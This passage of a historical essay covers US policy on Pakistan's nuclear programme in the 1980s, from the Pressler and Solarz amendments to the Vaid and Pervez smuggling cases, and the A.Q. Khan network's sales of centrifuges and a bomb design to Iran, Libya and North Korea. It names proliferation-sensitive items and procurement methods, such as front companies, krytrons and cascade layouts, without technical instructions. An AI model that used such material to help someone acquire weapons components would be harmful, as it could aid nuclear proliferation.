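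| Pressler (1985) | The president did not certify, each year, that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device and that US aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one | Aid and sales of military equipment | Only by signing the certificate |

The Glenn amendment of 1977 extended the Symington amendment's penalties to countries that acquired reprocessing technology, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, or that exploded a nuclear device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission*.

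The Pressler amendment was a compromise. Senator John Glenn and others wanted the president to certify that Pakistan neither possessed a nuclear weapon nor was developing one, which Reagan could hardly have done honestly in 1985. The White House and its supporters in Congress won a version that required him to certify only that Pakistan did not possess one, as the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* recounts. Pakistan could therefore enrich uranium and try to buy bomb parts without losing its aid, as long as the president could still certify that it had no finished device. Congress gave the president no power to waive the requirement, so the aid had to stop if he could not make the certification.

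### How Afghanistan changed the policy

President Carter cut off aid under the Symington amendment in April 1979, after US intelligence discovered the enrichment plant at Kahuta. Washington had begun to retreat by June, before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. In a June cable, the State Department concluded that its efforts to keep nuclear technology out of South Asia had "reached a dead end". Officials ruled out embargoes, partly because they worried about Pakistan's stability. They no longer believed they could reverse the enrichment programme, but hoped to talk Pakistan out of a nuclear test and were ready to lift the new sanctions as part of a bargain.

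By September, Carter's officials were calling this a "no-test/no-transfer" approach. It depended on other Western donors also pressing Pakistan. Ambassador Gerard Smith toured Europe to ask for their help and found little support. Smith had already warned Pakistan's foreign minister that the country was "entering the valley of death" because India could destroy it. The minister replied that the value of a nuclear capability lay "in its possession, not in its use".

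The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made it much harder to return to a tougher policy. In January 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being" and strengthen Pakistan against the Soviet Union. American help for the Afghan resistance had to pass through Pakistan, which gave its military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, considerable leverage. The Pakistanis regarded Carter's offer of aid as "peanuts". Reagan offered billions of dollars and F-16 fighters, and in 1981 Congress waived the Symington amendment for five years, on conditions that included ending aid if Pakistan tested a weapon.

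Reagan's officials also presented the aid as nonproliferation policy. In a paper of April 1981, the State Department argued that a closer security relationship would make Pakistan feel safer, and so more willing to forgo a nuclear test or at least delay it. A few weeks earlier, the department's intelligence bureau had concluded that "Pakistan will not give up this program". Both could be right only if Washington's real aim was now to prevent a test rather than a bomb.

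The theory did badly in its first test. In the spring of 1982, US officials found Pakistani agents trying to buy metal hemispheres for nuclear explosives. In July, Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia about this. Zia conceded in person that the intelligence must be right, but his written reply called it a "total fabrication". Walters reported that either Zia did not know the facts or he was the "most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met".

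Walters went back in October with drawings of Chinese-influenced weapon designs and warned that aid was in "grave jeopardy". Zia denied everything again and asked for an advanced radar warning receiver to go with the F-16s. The CIA's deputy director advised against supplying it, because Pakistan would probably let China examine it. Officials who favoured the sale answered that if Washington refused, it would lose the influence it needed to restrain Pakistan's nuclear programme, and Pakistan got the receiver. This argument can justify almost any concession, because if Washington's influence depends on aid, threatening to cut the aid always puts that influence at risk.

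In November, Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan of "overwhelming evidence that Zia has been breaking his assurances". When Zia visited Washington the next month, Reagan told him that Pakistan must not assemble or test a nuclear device, transfer the technology for one, violate international safeguards, or reprocess plutonium outside them. Reagan did not yet set a limit on enrichment, Pakistan's main route to the bomb.

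Washington was firmer with the companies that sold to Pakistan. Under Carter and Reagan, US diplomats pressed other governments to block exports of nuclear-related equipment. Pakistani buyers were active in Belgium, Finland, Japan, Sweden and Turkey, among other places. American officials thought they could delay the programme this way, and even set it back, but did not expect to stop it. Pressing these governments put little at risk in Afghanistan, which helps explain why Washington did so but did not act on its warnings to Zia about aid.

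### Nazir Ahmed Vaid and the krytrons

In the summer of 1984, US customs agents arrested a Pakistani, Nazir Ahmed Vaid, at Houston's airport. He had been trying to buy 50 krytrons, high-speed switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon, and smuggle them out of the country. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) contains some of the official papers on what followed.

The government had documents linking Vaid to S. A. Butt, who ran a purchasing network in Europe for Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, but its lawyers in Houston did not understand why they mattered. The judge imposed a gag order. According to Seymour Hersh, the journalist who investigated the case, the defence secured a stipulation that kept Pakistan's weapons programme out of the trial. Vaid was guilty of breaking the export laws, but under a plea bargain his only real punishment was deportation.

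Hersh reported the story in the New York Times on 25 February 1985, and suspected that the State Department had deliberately gone easy on Vaid. The department denied this, and some evidence supports the denial. In August 1984 its lawyers, worried by reports of a plea bargain, had drafted talking points urging the Justice Department to enforce the law vigorously, though it is unclear whether the Justice Department received the message. State's acting legal adviser also wrote that the department learned of the gag order only after it was issued, and of the evidence tying Vaid to Pakistan's weapons organisations only after the case was over. Yet the department's intelligence bureau had asked other agencies to tell prosecutors about Vaid's connection to Khan's laboratories, and months later it was still trying to find out whether they had.

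Arch Turrentine, a senior official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought Hersh's article "generally accurate". He blamed poor communication and mistakes at the Justice Department, but added that some people at the State Department "may have been reluctant to push too hard" for fear of upsetting relations with Pakistan. His judgement was cautious, though his agency had its own quarrel with State, and it fits neglect at least as well as a deliberate cover-up. Turrentine also worried that the outcome had given Pakistan an "erroneous signal" that Washington was relaxed about its weapons programme. The signal seems to have been accurate, since eight days after the article appeared the administration notified Congress that it planned to supply Pakistan with 500 Sidewinder missiles.

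The light sentence prompted Representative Stephen Solarz to write his amendment, which Congress passed that August. The State Department would have preferred stiffer penalties for smugglers to a law that threatened aid to their governments.

### The 5% limit

In the summer of Vaid's arrest, US officials were also arguing about how to threaten Zia. He had assured the US ambassador, Deane Hinton, that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5%, a level that can fuel a power reactor but not a bomb, and the officials wanted that assurance in writing.

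The agencies disagreed about what consequence Reagan should threaten if Zia broke the promise. ACDA wanted him to say that aid would end. The Pentagon favoured a warning of the "gravest impact", a phrase that State had used before. On 4 September, ACDA's director, Kenneth Adelman, told Reagan that vague language might lead Zia to expect American aid even while he stockpiled weapons. Adelman thought that Congress would end the aid anyway if Pakistan did so, and that a clear threat was therefore the best way to keep the partnership going. He did not present the decision as a choice between opposing Pakistan's bomb and keeping its help in Afghanistan.

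Reagan wrote to Zia on 12 September that enrichment above 5% "would have the same significance" as the acts he had warned against in 1982, and the same implications for the security relationship. This implied that aid was at risk, but Reagan did not say so explicitly. The talking points drafted for Hinton also mentioned no penalty, but they included an assurance to Zia that Washington remained "fully committed" to the common effort in Afghanistan.

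Zia replied in November. He congratulated Reagan on his re-election and denied any intention of making or exploding a nuclear device, but did not mention the 5% limit. Staff at the National Security Council were disappointed. But Michael Armacost, the under secretary of state for political affairs, thought the earlier promise left Washington "in good shape", and John Poindexter, the deputy national security adviser, noted that he had "tried to disabuse him of this warm feeling".

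In June 1986, Adelman reported that Pakistan had passed the 5% limit and was enriching uranium to levels high enough for "one or more nuclear devices". He wrote that Zia "has lied to us again" and would keep lying while Washington only "jawboned" him. Adelman wanted to make Zia choose between enrichment and aid, and thought he might well choose aid. The State Department preferred tacit threats. Pakistan's prime minister, Mohammad Khan Junejo, publicly reaffirmed the 5% commitment when he visited in July. State's briefing book for the visit included an estimate that Kahuta, at full capacity, could supply uranium for several bombs a year, and the department's assessment that Pakistan did not possess a bomb. Reagan signed the Pressler certificate that autumn.

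By August 1987 the evidence was worse. Armacost told Zia that, according to US information, Kahuta had enriched uranium to above 90%, which is weapons grade. Zia laughed this off and said Washington "will have to accept my word". He agreed to a meeting at which officials would confirm the 5% level.

Zia's lies about Pakistan's nuclear programme were useful to both governments. The Wilson Center notes that US officials feared Reagan could not give Congress the certification that aid depended on if Pakistan told them the truth. Zia had repeatedly promised not to "embarrass" the president. By the spring of 1987, the State Department described the danger as Zia possibly having to break that promise blatantly, and soon.

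### Arshed Pervez and the argument over Solarz

In July 1987, customs agents arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani national who had been trying to buy maraging steel and beryllium for his country's nuclear programme. Maraging steel is an exceptionally strong alloy, and Armacost told Zia that the grade Pervez wanted had no apparent use except in gas centrifuges. Prosecutors said the beryllium was for the part of a bomb that releases neutrons to start the chain reaction. Pervez was working for Multinational Inc., a front for Khan's network under Inam ul-Haq, a Pakistani brigadier. Undercover agents had taped Pervez's conversations. His notebooks contained the words "atom" and "military", and Inam had written to him that "personal interests must not be allowed to overtake national interests".

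The case seemed to fit the Solarz amendment closely. Within days, Norman Wulf, an ACDA official, checked it against the amendment's terms. He thought the evidence supported the view that the steel was for nuclear weapons and would contribute significantly to making a bomb, that the buyer was acting for his government, and that someone had tried to export the steel illegally. The papers in the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) show how State and ACDA then fought over what to do.

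The State Department's lawyers wanted to see the tapes, and the documents that Canadian authorities had seized, before reaching a conclusion. They also wondered whether a presidential finding would prejudice the trial, and they wanted the president to have as much discretion as possible over when to act. Solarz objected that Congress had meant the president to act on a preponderance of the evidence, without waiting for a verdict.

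The department's larger concern was Afghanistan. It planned to tell Congress that negotiations with Moscow had reached a "critical stage" and that the Soviets would have less reason to settle if they doubted that Washington could still work with Pakistan. This fear had some support. In 1985, CIA analysts had predicted that if American aid stopped, Zia would reduce his help to the Afghan resistance and intensify work on the bomb. They thought he might even fall from power. British and Australian diplomats in Islamabad expected Pakistan to seek an accommodation over Afghanistan if the aid ended.

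Adelman thought Washington was giving away its leverage. The waiver of the Symington amendment was due to expire on 30 September, and aid would stop unless Congress renewed the waiver. He doubted that Congress would do so if Reagan ignored such a clear violation. He suspected that the State Department would "lawyer their way around" the Solarz amendment. He proposed applying that amendment and offering a waiver only if Pakistan stopped its smuggling and accepted a verifiable halt to enrichment above 5%.

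In November he suggested a milder option, in which Reagan would apply the Solarz amendment but put off both the waiver decision and the Pressler certificate until January. Aid deliveries were not due to restart before December, so the delay would have done little harm in Afghanistan while leaving Pakistan unsure of the next payment. It would have been a low-risk way to test whether pressure worked. Shultz advised Reagan to certify at once.

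State's doubts about the evidence did not last. In late July its nuclear experts drafted a telegram telling other governments that the steel was "probably intended" for Pakistan's centrifuges. On 17 December, a jury convicted Inam and found Pervez guilty on five of eight counts, though not on the bribery charges. The same day, Reagan told Congress that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Twelve days later Morton Abramowitz, head of State's intelligence bureau, wrote to Armacost that the smuggling network "could not exist without the umbrella of government approval, protection, and funding".

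On 15 January 1988, Reagan applied the Solarz amendment and immediately waived it. He argued that ending aid would damage US strategic interests and was unlikely to restrain Pakistan's nuclear programme. He said Pakistan had promised to tighten its purchasing rules and still honoured "crucial nonproliferation criteria". As a last compromise, Wulf had suggested withholding some military equipment, such as airborne radar aircraft, until Pakistan reduced its enrichment, but someone wrote "NO" beside that paragraph.

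Pervez later won the right to a new trial after a Supreme Court decision strengthened his claim that the government had entrapped him. He pleaded no contest to the beryllium charge and left prison in April 1990.

These papers probably make the State Department's case look weaker than it was. Most of them came from ACDA's side of the argument, and Shultz's memorandum to Reagan against penalising Pakistan was still secret when the National Security Archive published the collection in 2013. But they leave little doubt about what the State Department knew by the end of 1987.

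### Did American officials warn Pakistan?

Inam left the United States just before he could be arrested. Richard Barlow, a CIA analyst who worked on Pakistan and said he had engineered the arrests, believed this was no accident. In an interview with the website Raw Story, reported by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, he alleged that State Department officials had tipped off the targets of sealed arrest warrants and illegally approved export licences for restricted goods.

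Barlow also described a secret briefing he gave to Solarz's subcommittee after the arrests. He said that, on CIA orders, he told its members there had been "scores" of illegal transactions that should have triggered the Solarz amendment, and that the buyers were agents of the Pakistani government. Officials involved in the Afghan war then tried to get him fired. He moved to the Pentagon in 1989 and, by his account, lost his job there after objecting that senior officials were lying to Congress about Pakistan's bomb.

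Abramowitz's memorandum supports what Barlow says he told Congress about the Pakistani government's role. The evidence on the tip-off is much less clear. When Armacost met Zia a few weeks after the arrest, he said the State Department had tried and failed to get information about the customs investigation. But he said "we did alert" the Pakistani government to a problem that it had to deal with quickly. He said US officials had done this by letter, through the ambassador and in meetings with Pakistan's foreign minister. Zia answered that he understood the idea of warning.

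Armacost may only have meant that Washington had told Pakistan to stop smuggling, which would have been normal diplomacy. He may also have been excusing State for not giving Pakistan a more specific warning, which would be closer to what Barlow alleged. If State had no details of the investigation, it could hardly have told Inam when to leave. The letters would help to settle this, but they were not among the published papers. Those papers also do not confirm the allegation about export licences.

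### Why the aid stopped in 1990

Congress let the Symington waiver lapse in September 1987, which temporarily halted new aid commitments. Reagan asked for another six-year waiver, but Congress granted only two and a half years. That December, Wulf warned Armacost that unless Pakistan showed real nuclear restraint, Washington was unlikely to sustain a significant relationship with it "in a post-Afghanistan environment".

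American aid to Pakistan continued for more than a year and a half after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, President Bush (1989) certified on 5 October that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Some US officials later acknowledged knowing by then that Pakistan had probably crossed some of the earlier red lines. According to notes in the U.S. Code, Bush issued a further determination in March 1990 under the provision that allowed him to waive the Symington amendment.

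In autumn 1990, President George H. W. Bush could no longer sign the Pressler certificate, and aid stopped. The United States could no longer deliver the 28 F-16s Pakistan had ordered, and they were still undelivered in June 1995, when Senator Larry Pressler defended his amendment in the Congressional Record (1995).

Pakistan's progress alone does not explain why certification stopped in 1990. Reagan had certified in December 1987, months after his officials told Zia that Kahuta had produced weapons-grade uranium. New intelligence may have made certifying harder by 1990, but the administration also had much less reason to give Pakistan the benefit of the doubt once the Soviets had left Afghanistan. Certifying carried the same political risks at home as before and brought a much smaller reward abroad. Bush had kept the aid going for a long time, so he does not seem to have been eager to punish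 Pakistan. But the Pressler amendment had no waiver, so he could not admit a violation and continue the aid anyway, as Reagan had done.

### How much of the charge of tolerance survives

Rabinowitz and Miller (2015) argue in *Keeping the bombs in the basement* that Washington did not make an exception for Pakistan. Drawing on declassified papers and interviews, they argue that it tried to stop friendly states such as Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from acquiring nuclear weapons. When it failed, it sought deals to prevent tests, public declarations, the building of usable weapons, and transfers to other countries. In Good Authority's *Why the Iran deal is a logical extension of U.S. nonproliferation policy*, they describe such deals as a sensible second-best option. A state that keeps its bomb hidden puts less pressure on its neighbours to build their own, so preventing a test is useful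 even after the state has a bomb.

Much of this fits the record. Washington pressed suppliers to refuse Pakistan's orders, arrested its smugglers and repeatedly warned Zia. Pakistan did not test a weapon until 1998, after India had done so. But the limit on testing may not have held Pakistan back much. In 1985, US officials preparing for a congressional hearing noted an expert view that Pakistan could have "high confidence" in its weapons technology without a real nuclear test. Pakistan also had a Chinese design that had already worked.

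The reviewers in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017) accepted that the United States had done more against proliferation than its critics usually acknowledge, but they doubted that nonproliferation had been as constant a priority as Rabinowitz and Miller suggest. Hal Brands pointed to Brown's remark about setting the issue aside. Julia Macdonald suspected that the United States would have gone further if these states had been less useful to it. Leopoldo Nuti thought strategic priorities had "clearly trumped" nonproliferation when the two conflicted, and noted that the Soviet Union behaved in much the same way. It did not criticise India's 1974 test, partly because a nuclear India could help to balance China.

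Macdonald's question is the most relevant here. Washington's conduct counts as tolerance only if it had a workable option that it did not use, and there is a reasonable argument that cutting off aid would not have worked. The 1979 cut-off did not close Kahuta, and the 1990 cut-off did not prevent the 1998 tests. If the aim was to make Pakistan give up the bomb altogether, Washington may have been unable to achieve it.

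But Adelman and Wulf were asking for much less than that. They wanted to hold Pakistan to a limit that Zia had already accepted, when he was receiving far more American aid than in 1979 and had more to lose. They proposed several ways to do this, including the two-month delay, which would have interrupted hardly any aid. These might have failed, but Washington never tested them because it would not risk losing Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. That priority was defensible during a war, but Washington still chose to tolerate enrichment to weapons grade and smuggling from American soil.

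The United States enforced its demands against suppliers much more readily than against Pakistan itself. Its firmest demand of Pakistan was that it not test a nuclear device. Reagan also told Zia in 1982 not to transfer the technology for such a device to anyone else. By the end of the decade, Khan had probably begun supplying Iran with centrifuge parts.

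## What the Khan network sold to Iran, Libya and North Korea

Khan's first known sale of centrifuge technology was to Iran in 1987, the same year US customs agents arrested Arshed Pervez for trying to buy steel for Pakistan's own centrifuges. By then Khan was both buying and selling, often through the same people. Libya and North Korea became customers in the 1990s.

The evidence is best for Libya, which opened its programme to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in December 2003. Iran disclosed less and changed its account several times. North Korea has told inspectors almost nothing, so most of what outsiders know about its purchases comes from leaked intelligence, a memoir by Pakistan's president and a visit by American scientists in 2010.

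### From buying to selling

Khan slowly turned the import operation that supplied Pakistan into an export business (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006, *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*). He did not need a new organisation because his suppliers already knew how to make the parts and ship them discreetly.

Khan also had old centrifuges to sell. By the mid-1990s Pakistan had replaced its first centrifuge model, the P-1, with the P-2. The P-2's maraging steel rotor spins significantly faster than the P-1's aluminium one, according to ISIS (2008), Albright's research institute in Washington. Pakistan no longer wanted its P-1s, but they were still valuable to a country that had no centrifuges.

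Albright and Hinderstein think Khan wanted to profit and to bring his collaborators more business, and was also moved by pan-Islamism and hostility to Western controls on nuclear technology. Religion can't explain his dealings with North Korea. In the late 1980s, he and his colleagues published technical articles about centrifuges that included details Western governments kept classified. The articles may also have served as advertisements.

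Khan's main partner in the export business was B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai. Tahir later gave his version of events to investigators in Malaysia, and much of it appears in the Malaysian Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004). He took over his family's company in 1985, won contracts to sell air conditioners to Khan's laboratories, and got to know Khan and the middlemen who supplied him. By his account, each middleman had a speciality. A German engineer took part in talks with Iran in the mid-1980s. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, prepared some centrifuge parts, including safety valves, and obtained others from companies around Europe. A Turkish supplier provided electrical cabinets and voltage regulators.

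Tahir described this as a loose network without a head or deputy head, which was clearly in his interest because he was the most likely deputy. But the IAEA's closing report on Libya, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), describes a similar division of work. The centrifuge know-how came from one source, while intermediaries coordinated deliveries and subcontracted the manufacturing. For Libya's largest order, the intermediaries used suppliers in 13 countries, including Germany, Japan, South Africa, South Korea and Turkey.

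### A factory in Malaysia

The network could get centrifuge parts from people who apparently did not know what they were making. In 2001, for example, Tahir approached Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a subsidiary of a Malaysian oil-services group, with what he presented as an order for oil and gas components. SCOPE's factory in Shah Alam had about 30 permanent staff. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million at the time.

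In April 2002, SCOPE hired Urs Tinner, Friedrich Tinner's son, as a technical consultant on Tahir's recommendation. Urs Tinner installed machine tools that he had imported with the help of his father and brother. He also recommended buying 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German metals firm, and chose grades that were not subject to export controls. ISIS's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* includes a delivery note for aluminium tube in 2.3-metre lengths. SCOPE made each length into two outer casings for P-2 centrifuges.

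SCOPE made 14 types of component and sent them to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. Staff told the Malaysian Police that Tinner took back his drawings whenever they finished a component, saying he was protecting trade secrets, and that he erased the copies on the factory's computer. He left in October 2003, the month the authorities intercepted the BBC China, and reportedly took the computer's hard disk with him.

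The containers seized from the ship held 2,208 casings in boxes with SCOPE's logo. Each centrifuge has one outer casing, so this suggests parts for about 2,200 machines, more than twice the 1,000 in Laufer's chronology.

The police concluded that SCOPE's managers did not know what the parts were for. They showed photographs of the parts to Malaysian nuclear experts, who could not say for certain that they belonged to a centrifuge. The police seem to have been keen to clear a Malaysian company, and even suggested viewing the seizure of the cargo "with scepticism". But the experts' difficulty is believable, because SCOPE made only 14 of the P-2's roughly 100 different parts, and Libya received no rotating parts from any supplier. Someone would have needed to see many more parts together to recognise the machine.

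### Iran, 1987 to 1999

In the mid-1980s Iran tried to buy reactors and other nuclear technology from several countries, mostly without success. Iran told IAEA inspectors that it then decided to get enrichment technology on the black market (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions*, 2007). The head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization wrote to the prime minister about the plan on 28 February 1987, asking for full confidentiality, and the prime minister endorsed it a week later. These documents put Iran's first purchase about two years earlier than Laufer's chronology does.

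The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) describes the network's offer to Iran, a single handwritten page that listed a disassembled centrifuge, drawings for a "complete plant" and materials for 2,000 machines. Iran said it took only the drawings and components of one or two centrifuges, and bought some of the other equipment directly from other suppliers. One of the drawings showed how to arrange six cascades of 168 machines each, and a small plant of 2,000 centrifuges, in the same hall.

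The network also offered equipment for turning uranium hexafluoride back into metal and casting it. Iran said it had not bought this equipment, but it did receive a 15-page document about the process. The document covered casting and machining uranium into hemispheres, two of which can form the core of a bomb. Iran said the network had sent the document without being asked. Even if that is true, Khan's associates were already offering help with more than enrichment in 1987.

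Iran made slow progress over the next six years. By its own account, it assigned only three researchers to the project and had no contact with the network. The next deal began in 1993. Iran said the network had approached an Iranian company unprompted, but the IAEA could not confirm this. Between 1994 and 1996, Iran received components for 500 P-1 centrifuges and what looked like a second copy of the P-1 drawings, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004).

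Tahir told the Malaysian Police that he had shipped Iran two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan in 1994 or 1995. He said an Iranian paid about $3 million for them in United Arab Emirates dirhams. The cash arrived in two briefcases and went to the apartment Khan used when he visited Dubai.

The IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of the goods in this second deal. A 1992 United Nations embargo on Libya had left much of its equipment in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists saw some of it. This fits Tahir's story if the network had filled Libya's order from Pakistan's old stock. It is unclear whether Libya had already paid for the goods that went to Iran.

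Many of the parts were bad. Iran met the intermediaries up to ten times between 1996 and 1999, by its own account to complain about quality and ask technical questions. At a meeting in Dubai in 1996, the network gave Iran a full set of general P-2 drawings to compensate for the bad parts. The P-2 was a much better centrifuge than the older model those parts were copied from.

### Libya, 1984 to 2003

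Khan tried to sell to Libya before he sold anything to Iran. In January 1984 he told a senior Libyan official what it would take to make material for a bomb, and offered centrifuge technology. Libya turned him down because it decided it lacked the skilled people and industry. It already had a foreign expert working on centrifuges, who stayed until 1992 without producing one that worked.

Libya and Khan made a deal after further meetings between 1989 and 1991. In January 1991 Libya received design papers and some components for the P-1, which it called the L-1, but Libyan officials thought the information was not worth what they had paid. The embargo stopped the rest of the deal in 1992.

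Libya, the most cooperative of Khan's customers, told inspectors none of this in 2003. It said its dealings with Khan began in 1995, leaving out a decade of earlier dealings. Crail's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* recounts that Libya gave a fuller history only after members of the network had contradicted it.

The larger trade began when Libya renewed contact in 1995. The IAEA found that Libya received 20 assembled P-1s in 1997, with components for 200 more. In September 2000 it received two P-2s, one of which lacked the coating that protects a centrifuge from the corrosive gas. Libya nevertheless ordered 5,000 P-2s and later raised the order to 10,000. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that a plant of that size could have made enough highly enriched uranium for more than ten bombs a year.

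Khan's network offered Libya a turnkey plant, including pipes, power supplies, training and technical support. It also sold Libya a workshop, code-named Workshop 1001, where Libyans would make more centrifuges and replace broken ones. Its lathes, furnaces and other equipment came mainly from or through Spain and Italy. Tahir said a middleman arranged two courses in Spain for seven or eight Libyan technicians.

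The network often failed to complete the orders it took. Libya began receiving large quantities of P-2 components in December 2002, but without rotors it couldn't assemble any new machines. Tahir said Libya had also paid for pipes that another middleman failed to get from South Africa. Libya gave the IAEA detailed information about its payments, but the agency's closing report does not include a total.

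Libya was also short of uranium hexafluoride. It had discussed buying 20 tonnes from the network but received only about two, in two small cylinders in September 2000 and a large one in February 2001. Two tonnes might yield less than 7 kg of weapons-grade uranium, about a quarter of what Khan reckoned one bomb needed.

All three cylinders had been in North Korea before they reached Libya, according to the IAEA findings reproduced in the Foreign Policy Association's *Proof in the Pudding*. The agency thought the gas in the large cylinder had very likely come from North Korea, so the country was probably supplying one of Khan's customers while it was a customer itself. Pollack (2011) notes that other governments were already accusing North Korea of shipping the gas through Pakistan when it promised in October 2006 to prohibit any nuclear transfer.

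### The bomb design

Libya received papers on how to design and make a nuclear weapon in late 2001 or early 2002. Inspectors reportedly got them in two white plastic bags that came from a Pakistani clothing shop. According to Albright and Hinderstein, the papers covered the theory of the weapon, its assembly and the purpose of each component, and included drawings of about 95% of the parts. For the remaining parts, Libya would have needed either to go back to the supplier or to develop and test them itself.

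The design appears to be the one Pakistan had acquired from China, for a warhead of about 500 kg and less than a metre across. According to press reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the papers included Chinese text and step-by-step assembly instructions. Albright and Hinderstein say all the drawings and the key documents were in English. Both accounts can be true if the Chinese text was in the less important papers, or in notes on the important ones.

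The warhead was too big for Libya's own missiles, but it apparently could have fitted North Korea's No Dong or Iran's Shahab-3. Libya said it had done nothing with the design and had not even assessed whether it was any good. The IAEA found no sign of weapons work in Libya and judged that the country lacked the ability to design or make the components. The design was of little immediate use to Libya, which had no bomb fuel and no ability to machine it.

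### North Korea and the missile trade

Pakistan wanted North Korea's No Dong missile, which could carry at least 700 kg for 1,000 km or more. The Pressler amendment had stopped deliveries of the F-16s that Pakistan planned to use to carry its bombs, and the Chinese M-11 could reach only targets in western India. Pakistani officials went to see a No Dong prototype in 1992 and attended a test launch in May 1993, according to *Pakistan and North Korea* (2002), a paper from the International Institute for Strategic Studies. Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto visited Pyongyang that December, and in late 1995 a North Korean marshal brokered a missile deal in Pakistan.

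The Congressional Research Service cites a report that North Korea sent Pakistan 5 to 12 sets of missile parts between 1994 and 1997, which North Korea denies. Many observers also believed that Pakistan took 12 to 25 complete missiles later in the decade. Pakistan renamed the No Dong missile the Ghauri and tested it in April 1998, with North Korean crews present. Khan's laboratories ran the project. The IISS thought Khan might have backed the purchase to restore his laboratories' standing, because the rival Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission had the Chinese missiles and had taken the lead in bomb design.

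Pakistan's missile trade with North Korea gave Khan a way to send centrifuges there. Cargo flights between the two countries rose from about three a month in autumn 1997 to about nine a month in January 1998, and Khan apparently made 13 visits to North Korea. Outsiders had trouble distinguishing the missile trade from the nuclear trade. In 1997, for example, a North Korean diplomat in Pakistan arranged for a Moscow institute to supply both countries with maraging steel, which they could have used for rocket casings or centrifuge rotors.

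Pakistan at first denied sending North Korea any nuclear technology. President Musharraf said in February 2004 that an investigation had found transfers only to Iran and Libya. He admitted the North Korean transfer in his memoir in September 2006, and wrote that he believed it had included some of Pakistan's most advanced centrifuges. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's inspections, estimates that North Korea received about two dozen P-1 and P-2 centrifuges, along with other equipment and a little uranium hexafluoride.

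The date of the delivery to North Korea is uncertain. *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity* (Heinonen, 2020) places it after 1997 but notes other accounts that date it to 2000 or 2002. The quantity is also uncertain. A Japanese press report gave a figure of 2,000 to 3,000 rotors. If that was right, North Korea received the hardest parts to make for a large enrichment plant already finished.

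### Did Pakistan pay for missiles with centrifuges?

Pakistan may have traded centrifuges for what it got from North Korea, although Musharraf said it had bought everything "with money". Pakistan's foreign reserves fell to $773 million in 1996, enough for about three weeks of imports, and North Korea had a use for centrifuges. North Korea's 1994 agreement with the United States focused on its plutonium programme, and enriched uranium offered another route to a bomb, one that satellites would have trouble spotting. The IISS thought a swap plausible, and doubted that Khan could have arranged one without at least tacit approval from above.

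The IISS wrote in November 2002, a month after the allegation became public, and had to rely heavily on unnamed officials. Heinonen later supported its view, saying that the IAEA had information that nuclear cooperation was part of the missile agreement, and that a recent history of the Bhutto family confirmed this.

But the missile trade alone may explain the rise in flights and official visits. Pakistan avoided default in 1996 with help from the International Monetary Fund, so it may have had enough cash to buy the missiles. Khan could have used the missile trade as cover to sell centrifuges for his own profit, while Pakistan might have paid for the missiles in cash. The two trades were probably connected, but there is no public proof that Pakistan traded centrifuges for the missiles. Records of cash payments would help settle the question, and some critics have said that Pakistan should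 be able to produce them.

### The plant at Yongbyon

In November 2006, few observers believed that North Korea had a working enrichment plant, according to the Congressional Research Service. Four years later, it showed one to a group of visiting Americans that included Siegfried Hecker, a former head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) describes a modern facility with 2,000 centrifuges, which Hecker thought resembled the P-2. His hosts said they had started building the plant in April 2009.

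The centrifuges stood in six cascades of about 333 each. Khan had given his network a design for a cascade of 344 P-2 centrifuges (Albright and Brannan, 2011, *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Safeguards Report on the Democratic People's Republic*). After interviewing Hecker, IAEA officials found the layout and the size of the casings "broadly consistent" with a design the network had circulated. The IAEA had no access to the plant and could not confirm its setup or whether it was running.

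The resemblance is good evidence that North Korea had Khan's design, but it does not show who made the machines. The Associated Press suggested that North Korea bought them before the network collapsed and then stored them. It seems more likely that, as Heinonen says, North Korea learned to make them. Albright had identified purchases in about 2002 and 2003 that could have been enough for 8,000 to 12,000 P-2 centrifuges. Heinonen reasons that North Korea must have had an earlier development site, which nobody has located.

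### How far each buyer got

Libya placed by far the largest order and made the least progress.

| Buyer | Centrifuges, parts and drawings | Uranium hexafluoride | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | P-1 drawings and sample parts in 1987, parts for 500 P-1s in 1994–96, P-2 drawings in 1996 | Made its own, containing about 266 tonnes of uranium, by November 2007 | First put uranium into a centrifuge in 1999 and had 2,952 machines in cascades in 2007 |
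| Libya | P-1 drawings and parts in 1991, 20 P-1s and parts for 200 more in 1997, two P-2s in 2000, some parts for 10,000 P-2s from 2002 | Bought about 2 tonnes | Ran one centrifuge without uranium in 2000, but never completed a cascade |
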